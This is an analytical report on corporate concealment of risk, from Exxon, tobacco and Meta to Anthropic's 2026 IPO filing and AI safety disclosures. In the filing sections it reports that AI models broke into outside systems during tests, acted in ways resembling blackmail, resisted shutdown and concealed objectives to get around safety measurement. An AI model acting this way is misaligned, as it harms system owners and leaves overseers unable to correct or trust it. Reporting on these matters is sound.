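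ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone, and its scientists published much of their climate research in academic journals. The public could have learned the same facts from university and government scientists, whose projections Supran and colleagues found to be no better than Exxon's. The case against the company is therefore that its leaders told the public something its own scientists had given them good reason to doubt. Exxon's record is strong evidence of playing down a risk because the company's internal view was written down, included numbers and turned out to be right.

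Exxon's silence about the value of its assets also left shareholders uninformed, and they eventually objected. In 2017, despite the board's opposition, about 62% of the votes cast at the annual meeting supported a proposal for the company to report how climate policy would affect its business. In 2021 a small investment fund, Engine No. 1, won three board seats with the help of much larger investors. Most of the misleading statements were many years old by then, so these votes don't show what shareholders would have wanted in 1999. But they are evidence against the idea that shareholders always prefer silence, particularly when a danger threatens their own money. New York's attorney general also took ExxonMobil to trial for allegedly deceiving investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules, but the judge ruled for the company in 2019.

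### What a federal judge found about cigarettes

The tobacco companies have the worst record, and it is the one a court has examined in the most detail. The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that they had lied about the diseases that smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes, the harm from second-hand smoke, and their marketing to young people.

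Tobacco companies' public statements differed widely from their private ones. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal paper that the company was in the business of "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, testified to Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Kessler wrote that the companies had sold their product with "a single-minded focus on their financial success". She also criticised their lawyers, who had helped to choose which research the industry paid for and to keep damaging results out of court. The lawyers were mainly trying to protect the companies from injury lawsuits by smokers. Shareholders also had a lot of money at stake. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris returned almost 20% a year from 1957 to 2003, more than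 any other surviving company in the original S&P 500 index.

The judgment barely reduced those returns. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that this part of the racketeering law allows only orders that prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and after years of appeals the first ones appeared in newspapers in November 2017.

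In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the rest of the industry by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. It also agreed to hand over internal documents about the industry. The admission was part of a deal that settled claims by 22 states. It was in the interest of Liggett's shareholders, because the company had only about 2% of the US market and could not have survived losing many lawsuits. Kessler later exempted Liggett from her orders because she saw no reasonable likelihood that it would break the law again.

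### Meta's research on young users

Of these companies, Meta is the closest to the AI industry because it also develops AI. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of its internal documents. A 2019 slide about Instagram, its photo-sharing service, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Earlier in 2021, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

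Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. It said that for the survey's eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That is a reasonable point about the slide, though Meta published the slides only after the leak. Survey answers like these also can't prove what caused the girls' distress.

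Court filings made public in November 2025 described a 2020 experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then abandoned the research and withheld the result, and that one employee compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers had told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

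In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its services were for children and set penalties of $375 million, less than the company's average daily revenue in 2025. The Los Angeles verdict on addictive design came the same week. Both cases concerned harm to children, and neither jury had to decide whether Meta had hidden any particular study.

Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders could not have forced the company either to keep quiet or to be candid. Some have repeatedly proposed that it report on child safety, and they have lost. McRitchie's suit failed too. If money explains Meta's conduct, the pressure most likely comes from advertising revenue and the value of Zuckerberg's own shares.

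### How managers handle ordinary bad news

These companies faced unusually damaging facts, but accounting researchers have looked for the same habit in routine business news, where they can study thousands of announcements.

*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) uses share prices to test whether managers delay bad news. If managers let good news leak out as it arrives but hold back bad news in the hope that something will offset it, investors will already have heard most of the good news by the time of a formal announcement. The share price will then rise only a little on good news but fall sharply on bad news, which comes as a surprise. Among US companies, the price did react more strongly to bad news than to good, which suggests that managers on average delay bad news.

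In *Do managers really disclose bad news early?*, Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 18,053 revised profit forecasts by Japanese companies and found the opposite. Over the five days around the announcement, shares rose 3.8% on good news and fell 2.6% on bad news. Adjusting for the size of each revision narrowed the gap from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3.

They think the difference comes from the rules. Profit forecasts are voluntary in the United States, but almost every listed Japanese company publishes one each year and must announce a revision if its expected sales change by at least 10% or its expected earnings by at least 30%. Investors can therefore compare a company's results with its forecast, and managers have less room to wait. Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the rules caused the earlier disclosure.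 But it suggests that delay is not inevitable at companies with shareholders.

Other research suggests that managers delay bad news because they fear for their jobs. According to the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, Baginski, Campbell and others doubted an earlier finding that the delays had ended in 2000, when a new rule required US companies to tell all investors important news at the same time. A chief executive can obey that rule by telling nobody. According to Singapore Management University, the researchers found that the delays had continued, except among chief executives whose contracts promised them a large enough payment if they were dismissed. If a duty to shareholders caused the delays, a severance payment should make no difference.

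Pressure on the share price can also affect how managers disclose bad news. In 2005 US regulators lifted some limits on short selling (betting that a share will fall) for a selected group of companies. *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision* (2015) treats this as a natural experiment. Managers who faced more short selling still disclosed bad news, but they made their bad-news forecasts less precise and their bad-news annual reports harder to read. Paying managers in shares may not help. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* cites one study in which it made them more open and another in which it seemed to make them hold back, perhaps because they could sell the shares too soon.

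In all these studies, managers delayed giving bad news to the shareholders themselves, which is hardly an act of loyalty to them. The delays also usually ended within months, because the accounts eventually reveal a poor year. Nothing forces out news of a danger to strangers that quickly.

### The companies nobody sued

DuPont, Exxon, the cigarette makers, Meta and Boeing are well known because lawsuits or leaks exposed their documents. A company that found a danger and promptly announced it would have left little for lawyers to uncover. Suppose 1,000 companies discover a serious danger, 900 disclose it and 100 hide it, and lawsuits later expose 10 of those that hid it. Anyone who studied only those 10 would conclude that every company hides what it knows, although only a tenth of these companies did.

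But the same numbers leave 90 companies that hid a danger and were never found out. If DuPont was as unlucky as Shapira and Zingales think, there may be many more like it. As evidence, they cite the reports that US law requires chemical companies to file on substantial risks from their products. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Some companies may have sent in trivial findings to be safe, but failing to report was clearly common in the industry and not limited to the few companies that ended up in court.

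Examples of companies that disclosed a danger early, despite the cost, are harder to find, partly because they are less interesting to write about. Johnson & Johnson is the usual example. In 1982, after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and seven people died, it recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million. It regained most of its market within about a year. But the deaths were already on the news, and a poisoner had caused them, so the company had no secret to reveal.

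DuPont's own handling of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, is a better comparison. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs. In early March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Heckert had been a director of the company when it decided to go on releasing C8.

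DuPont reacted very differently to CFCs and C8, though some of its leaders were the same in both cases. Outside scientists had been publishing research on CFCs since 1974, governments had agreed in 1987 to limit them, and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell. With C8, DuPont itself held nearly all the available information and had no replacement ready. This fits the pattern Shapira and Zingales describe, in which fear for a company's reputation deters harm best when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and poorly when it is delayed, scattered and uncertain.

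### How far the comparison reaches

Like DuPont, AI developers run many of the tests that reveal their products' dangers, and they can choose not to run them. Outsiders can experiment with a model once it is on sale, whereas nobody outside DuPont and 3M could do so with C8. But outsiders can't test models that a developer uses only internally.

Timing gives AI companies less reason to stay silent than it gave DuPont, whose executives could expect to retire before any reckoning. AI is moving so fast that the people who decide to hide a finding this year may well still be in charge when the consequences arrive. Discounted at 10% a year, a $1 billion penalty due in three years is worth about $750 million today, so delay would do little to reduce it. However, a company ruined by the disaster couldn't pay the penalty.

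The gravest harm from AI has not happened. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's forecasts against forty years of temperature readings, but there is no similar record for checking Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which included people misusing AI. Exxon's case still shows that a company can play down a predicted harm as well as one that has already happened, because in the early 1980s most of the warming its scientists predicted was decades away.

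Nobody at DuPont expected C8 to hurt the shareholders, who mostly lived far from the plant. An AI catastrophe could kill shareholders, executives and their families along with everyone else. DuPont took more care when its own people were at risk, and moved its female workers within weeks while the neighbours went on drinking the water. AI staff would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which gives them a stronger personal reason to speak up. But many tobacco executives smoked, and they still weren't candid about the danger.

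The most obvious difference is that the heads of several AI companies have warned the public that their technology could be disastrous, while no tobacco chief executive of the 1960s said anything comparable about cigarettes. Exxon's record is a reason not to give this too much weight, because its scientists published sound climate research in journals while its chief executive dismissed climate models in speeches. An AI company could likewise be frank about the risks of AI in general but evasive about those of the model it is selling.

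Meta is a much closer precedent for more familiar harms, such as a chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression, than for extinction. The victims of these harms are customers, the company can measure the effect on them, and the injuries appear within months. The customers' lawyers can also demand the company's research, as the families suing OpenAI can now do.

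## What AI companies tell investors about catastrophe

Researchers did not learn what DuPont and the cigarette makers knew until lawyers obtained the companies' files, often decades later. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks before anyone buys, and investors can sue it for leaving out a material one. Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 is probably the fullest such description by an AI company. Seven weeks earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had described the same dangers without a lawyer's help, so the two accounts can be compared.

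### What Anthropic's staff said in September

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry, after three years of training AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his complaint that both companies were rushing to build superintelligent AI that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and he wrote that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

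Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) includes his caveat, which many headlines left out, that the risk from current models was low.

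Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Hubinger's figure is a guess, but not an unusual one. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI.

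Coxon had little financial stake in Anthropic's success. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, though he feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. None of the three accused the company of hiding a test result. Their posts are evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, which is usually the hardest thing to prove when a company is accused of playing down a risk.

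The AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was "intellectually honest", the risk "better appear on their S-1", the filing for its coming stock market listing (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

### What Anthropic told investors in October

Anthropic's IPO filing does mention catastrophic risk. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and those from Meta's 2012 listing at 15,600. But length is a poor measure of candour, since the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company rarely accused of endangering humanity, came to 50,400 words.

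ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence, in which Anthropic says people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The table compares that sentence with what Hubinger wrote.

| | Hubinger, September 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "We really do earnestly believe" | "Concerns have been raised", including "within our organization" |
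| Which AI | Superintelligence; risk from current models is low | "Sufficiently advanced AI systems" |
| Chance of extinction | Above 10% within a decade | No figure in press accounts of the warning |
| Defences | No plan yet for superintelligence | Danger arises if AI lacks "appropriate safeguards" |

Anthropic's version is softer in almost every row. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk "only in the passive voice", so the company reports a worry without saying whether it shares it. The condition about safeguards also makes the problem sound more manageable than Hubinger did. A reader could easily assume that appropriate safeguards exist and that the danger comes from developers who neglect them.

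Anthropic does not seem to have given investors a probability. None of the news reports that quote the warning includes one, and Nolan cited Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% without attributing it to the filing. Securities rules don't require probabilities, and companies rarely volunteer them. Lawyers also have a reason to leave them out, because the statute that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't apply when a company first sells shares to the public.

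The missing number still matters, because someone who read only the filing could not tell whether Anthropic's leaders put the chance of extinction at one in five or one in a million. Investors would want to know, and Amodei, who had to sign the filing as chief executive, had already given his own estimate elsewhere. Anthropic's directors may disagree about the odds, and the company may have no single estimate to report, but it could still have said that some of its senior people put the chance above 10%.

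### Blunter about its own models

Anthropic was much more direct about what its products had already done, telling investors that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills's article on the filing, one model gained administrator access with a password it had found, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

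It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It described its safeguards against misuse as "incomplete" and said they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News. It said its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons.

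Some of the admissions concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems with its models. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make the company's measurements of their alignment less reliable. They also do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and Nolan quotes a warning that misbehaviour in this work could produce "models operating outside of our intended controls".

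One would expect the opposite from a company that is loud about AI in general and quiet about the product it sells. Securities law probably explains part of the difference. After the court ruling on Google+, a company that described a past break-in as something that "could" happen would risk a lawsuit. Extinction hasn't happened, so a company can describe it vaguely without making that particular mistake. Much of the bad news was also already public because journalists had covered the break-ins over the summer, so repeating it did Anthropic less harm than revealing it would have.

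The filing is also fairly open about the conflict between safety and profit. Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned it may delay, restrict or withhold a model after worrying test results, which could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. Mowshowitz thinks the company still understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But shareholders who bought after reading that warning would find it hard to say that a costly delay had surprised them.

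### How much of this is legal self-protection

A cynical reader could attribute all of these disclosures to legal caution. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They do so because leaving out a risk that later materialises can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, while adding another paragraph costs almost nothing. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting on SpaceX's filing in April 2026, note that such disclosures help protect a company against future liability, and that listing an outcome doesn't necessarily mean anyone expects it.

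The law can't fully explain Anthropic's warning, however. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed under the same rules four months before Anthropic published its filing, yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If fear of lawsuits were enough to produce a warning about human extinction, SpaceX's lawyers should have written an equally striking one.

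Anthropic's past candour may have left it with less choice than SpaceX had. *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026), a web article published the day after Coxon resigned, argued that using the staff's words in the filing would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a signed concession that the product might be catastrophically dangerous. But playing down the danger, it said, would leave a serving team leader on record contradicting his employer. The article predicted "a translation", in which Anthropic would present the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The filing came close to this, but kept the words "existential risks to humanity".

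If this is right, securities law puts the most pressure to disclose on companies that have already spoken publicly about catastrophic risk. A developer whose executives and researchers have never mentioned extinction can more safely leave it out of a filing, because there are no such statements to quote against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to control what its staff post well before it goes public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a set of joke risk factors written in September, suggests why that could backfire. In one, the company warns investors that it can't guarantee employees will stay if it stops them from frightening everyone on social media.

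Anthropic's confidential draft from June should show whether the September posts changed the filing. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to publish such drafts before they start marketing their shares. If the phrase "within our organization" is missing from the June version, Coxon and Hubinger probably prompted the company to add it. If the phrase is there, Anthropic had decided to admit to internal worries before the posts appeared. The commission normally releases its comments to a company some weeks after a listing, and these might show whether its staff asked Anthropic about extinction.

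### Harm to the public as a cost to shareholders

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the filing covers risk zealously, but he objects that it presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as things that might cost Anthropic money.

The passages that Ortutay quotes support his claim. Anthropic says its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and so hurt the business. It also says that a serious incident at any AI company could hurt Anthropic's business by causing a public backlash and sweeping regulation. The passages contain little about the danger to people who might die in such an incident.

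The passage on insurance gives the clearest indication of the public's losses. Anthropic warns that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm. Shareholders face the risk that the company could go bankrupt, but the victims would be worse off, because they would bear whatever losses the company and its insurers couldn't pay. Risk factors are about shareholders' losses, which in the earlier example of a $5 trillion accident at a $500 billion company would be a tenth of the total.

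It is hard to blame Anthropic for this, since the form is meant to inform investors about risks to their investment. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how AI harms people who own no shares. He argues that it would suit a public benefit corporation, which must already report on how it serves the people it affects, and he complains that Anthropic's disclosures on that subject describe effort rather than results. He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in research with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills faded through reliance on software, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content.

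These harms are real, and he is right that the filing neglects some of them. By his count, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. But his register would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. It draws on investigations, court cases, and media and technical reports, so it is best at recording harms that have already happened. For future dangers, the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own safety policy are closer to what he wants, because they assess what a model might do to the public, not only the cost to the company.

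### SpaceX and its critics

Despite Musk's long record of warning about AI, the AI dangers that reporters found in SpaceX's filing were more immediate than extinction. SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children, and explicit images of people without their consent. It said it could lose access to some markets because of the resulting investigations, and that this "has occurred in the past". It also acknowledged that some modes of its chatbot Grok, including a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, carried heightened risks of exploitative imagery and misinformation.

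SpaceX was franker in its filing about sexualised images made by Grok than Musk, its chief executive, had been. Musk had said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, while one group of researchers estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images, some of them showing minors. SpaceX acknowledged only that there were allegations, but it told investors that they were serious enough to threaten the business.

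SpaceX also disclosed a reserve of about $530 million for litigation. Accounting rules require a reserve when a loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount. A 10% chance of a catastrophe meets neither condition, so even a company that believed Hubinger's figure would not record a reserve for it.

Two groups complained about what SpaceX was telling investors. The first was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley. Guidelight wrote an open letter with other safety groups before the filing was public, so they asked for disclosures and did not allege that SpaceX had left any out. According to WIRED, Guidelight wanted to know whether xAI would keep building advanced models and, if so, to see a public safety plan. It cited a Washington Post report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January. It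 also conceded that the company had improved in some ways, such as by letting the government test its models before release.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June, four days after SpaceX listed, alleging omissions unrelated to catastrophe. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group objected because SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders had left since February, or that Musk had said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group thought SpaceX should have considered whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion at which the merger had valued it.

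Guidelight's founders care about safety for its own sake, yet they wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" such as lawsuits and regulation. Anyone who wants to use securities law to get information about a danger to the public has to recast that danger as a financial risk, as Anthropic did, and explain why it is bad for the share price.

### The annual reports of larger companies

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta went public long ago and update their risk factors in annual reports. In their reports covering 2024, all three warned that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate content, infringe other people's rights or attract new regulation. None warned of human extinction, although Hassabis at Alphabet and Scott at Microsoft had both signed the 2023 statement about that risk.

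Materiality explains some of this restraint. An accident that wiped out a $200 billion AI business would destroy a company that had no other business, but it would cost a $4 trillion company 5% of its value. Materiality can't explain silence about extinction, which would destroy every company. The rules are also somewhat less strict for the larger companies, because the strictest liability applies to documents that a company uses to sell new shares, and an ordinary annual report usually isn't one.

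Other listed companies write about AI similarly. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies that file with the US regulator. The share that mentioned any AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies wrote mainly about legal trouble and competition, and many of the passages were generic. The researchers found growing attention to dangers for society, but they meant problems such as fraud and cyberattacks. Most of these companies only use AI, so they have less to disclose than its developers do.

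OpenAI's filing will be a better comparison. Its lawyers have now seen Anthropic's filing, and the company will have to publish its draft at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares. If the draft leaves out extinction, OpenAI will have to explain why a risk that Altman once called the greatest threat to humanity's existence no longer matters to investors.

### Whether investors punished the warnings

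Investors still bought about 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each in November, which raised $81.3 billion. The price rose by as much as 34% when trading opened and ended the day at just over $97, while the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

This is decent evidence against the strongest form of the argument for silence, that a frank warning ruins a company's chance of raising money. It doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on the share price. They had been public for more than three weeks when the shares started trading, so the $83 price probably already included any discount for them. If investors would have paid 5% more without the warnings, the sellers lost about $4 billion, and the first day's trading wouldn't show it.

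The 17% rise is also unremarkable. Banks usually price new shares below what the market will pay, and by Ritter's count US listings since 1980 have gained roughly 19% on average on their first day. Anthropic's rise means that its bankers could have sold the shares for more, whatever their reason for setting the lower price.

Many other things affected the price. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, but it had also lost $104 billion in nine months, though much of that was a one-off charge. Altman said demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply. Before the listing, Mowshowitz noted that prediction-market estimates of the company's value had fallen by about 4% after it reported third-quarter revenue, so people betting on its value were watching its sales. Anthropic had also been talking about extinction for years, so anyone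 who might have minded had already heard it.

Another reason not to read much into the price is that extinction would make other investments worthless too. Suppose that a share in an AI company and a government bond will each be worth $100 in ten years if all goes well. An investor who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction expects about $90 from either, so the warning gives her no reason to prefer the bond. Suppose instead that the 10% risk is of an accident that bankrupts the company but leaves the rest of the economy standing. She then expects $90 from the share and still $100 from the bond, so she will pay less for the share.

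Warning investors about extinction may therefore hurt a company's share price less than warning them about any other catastrophe. A finding that a particular model had failed a safety test, and might have to be withdrawn from the market, would hurt it far more. Anthropic's regular risk reports will eventually contain a surprise of that kind, and the change in its share price that day will be better evidence of the financial cost of candour than the listing was.

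## Whether commercial pressure has shaped AI companies' safety disclosures

Outsiders learn most of what they know about the danger of a particular AI model from its system card, the developer's research papers and people who have worked at the company, not from securities filings. Critics have accused the leading developers of restricting each of these sources for commercial reasons. It is usually fairly easy to show that a company withheld information, but much harder to establish its reasons for doing so.

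### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked some departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Windows Central reported that employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

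Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. On May 23, 2024, the company told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to disparage it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

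The agreements probably silenced some people, but nobody knows how much of what they would have said concerned catastrophic risk. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of a safety team, still complained publicly that OpenAI put "shiny products" before safety, though he didn't accuse it of hiding a result.

Departing employees risked losing large stakes in OpenAI, which was valued at $80 billion, but the purpose of the agreements is unclear. Many American employers offer severance pay in return for a similar promise not to criticize the company, though they rarely threaten to withhold pay that someone has already earned. OpenAI might have wanted to protect its fundraising, or its leaders might simply have disliked criticism, but none of the published documents includes a reason.

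In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts kept employees from raising safety concerns with federal regulators, according to a law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the commission to enforce its rules against such contracts swiftly and aggressively. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained their letter and wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. No public penalty appears to have followed.

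A month before the complaint became public, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, which six of them signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limits, safeguards and risks, and could not all be relied on to share it. The signatories blamed "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and did not believe that unusual company structures would be enough to overcome them.

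The signers asked the companies to drop any agreement that barred criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies to let staff raise concerns openly as long as staff protected trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

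Hilton and colleagues gave no example of a hidden finding, but a specific example might have breached the confidentiality agreements they criticized. Their letter is good evidence that insiders believed financial incentives were making companies less open, but weaker evidence about any particular disclosure.

Conditions have improved since then. California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, even when the danger is not illegal. In September 2026, Coxon accused OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence while he still owned shares in the company. The old terms could have made such criticism expensive. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry under their own names while working for Anthropic. But most insiders who talk to reporters about specific unreleased models still do so anonymously.

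### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025 several developers released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all.

| Model or product | Public release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Short card on April 16; longer report in late June | 22 days for the short card, about three months for the longer report |
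| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None of its own | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

Google had made the clearest promise. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report on every major model more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities that could responsibly be made public. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the model was almost certainly covered. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Google's launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

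On April 2, a Google spokesperson told reporters that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the model card released two weeks later was six pages long and that one governance expert called it "meager". Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

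By that schedule the longer report wasn't late, because Google still classed the March version as a preview. But anyone who could misuse the final model could also misuse the preview. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, Google had declined to confirm the institute's involvement, although it had promised in Seoul to explain governments' role in its testing.

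Two outside experts blamed competition. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that companies which broke such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be first had grown. They may well be right, but neither claimed to know what had happened inside Google. The delay shows only that Google was willing to launch the model before its safety report was ready.

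OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025), since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That is a defensible reading of the White House promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but it lets the company decide which of its own models count. OpenAI gave no commercial reason for skipping the report, and the critics who accused it of lowering its standards had no internal evidence of one.

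xAI's omission was the most striking, because Musk had been warning about AI since 2014. The day before the Grok 4 launch, an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team never mentioned this in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a system card existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and runs the Center for AI Safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. Marks called the lack of a report "reckless", though he works for a competitor.

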